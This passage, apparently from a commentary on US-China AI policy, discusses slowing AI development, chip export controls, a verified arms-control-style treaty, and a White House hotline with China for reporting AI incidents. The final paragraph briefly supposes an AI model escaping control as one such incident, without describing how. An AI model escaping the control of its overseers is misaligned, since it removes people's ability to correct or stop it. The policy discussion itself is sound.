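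Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might also slow down if those models improved more slowly. They also have fewer advanced chips, and Amodei wants the United States to tighten its export controls while it slows down. Mowshowitz accepts this argument and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But trying to restrict China's chips will make it harder to persuade China to accept the inspectors that a treaty on pace would need. Fortune reports that some experts favor an agreement modeled on nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

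So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step. Amodei welcomes the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each country could use it to warn the other about an escaped model, but neither would have to slow down.
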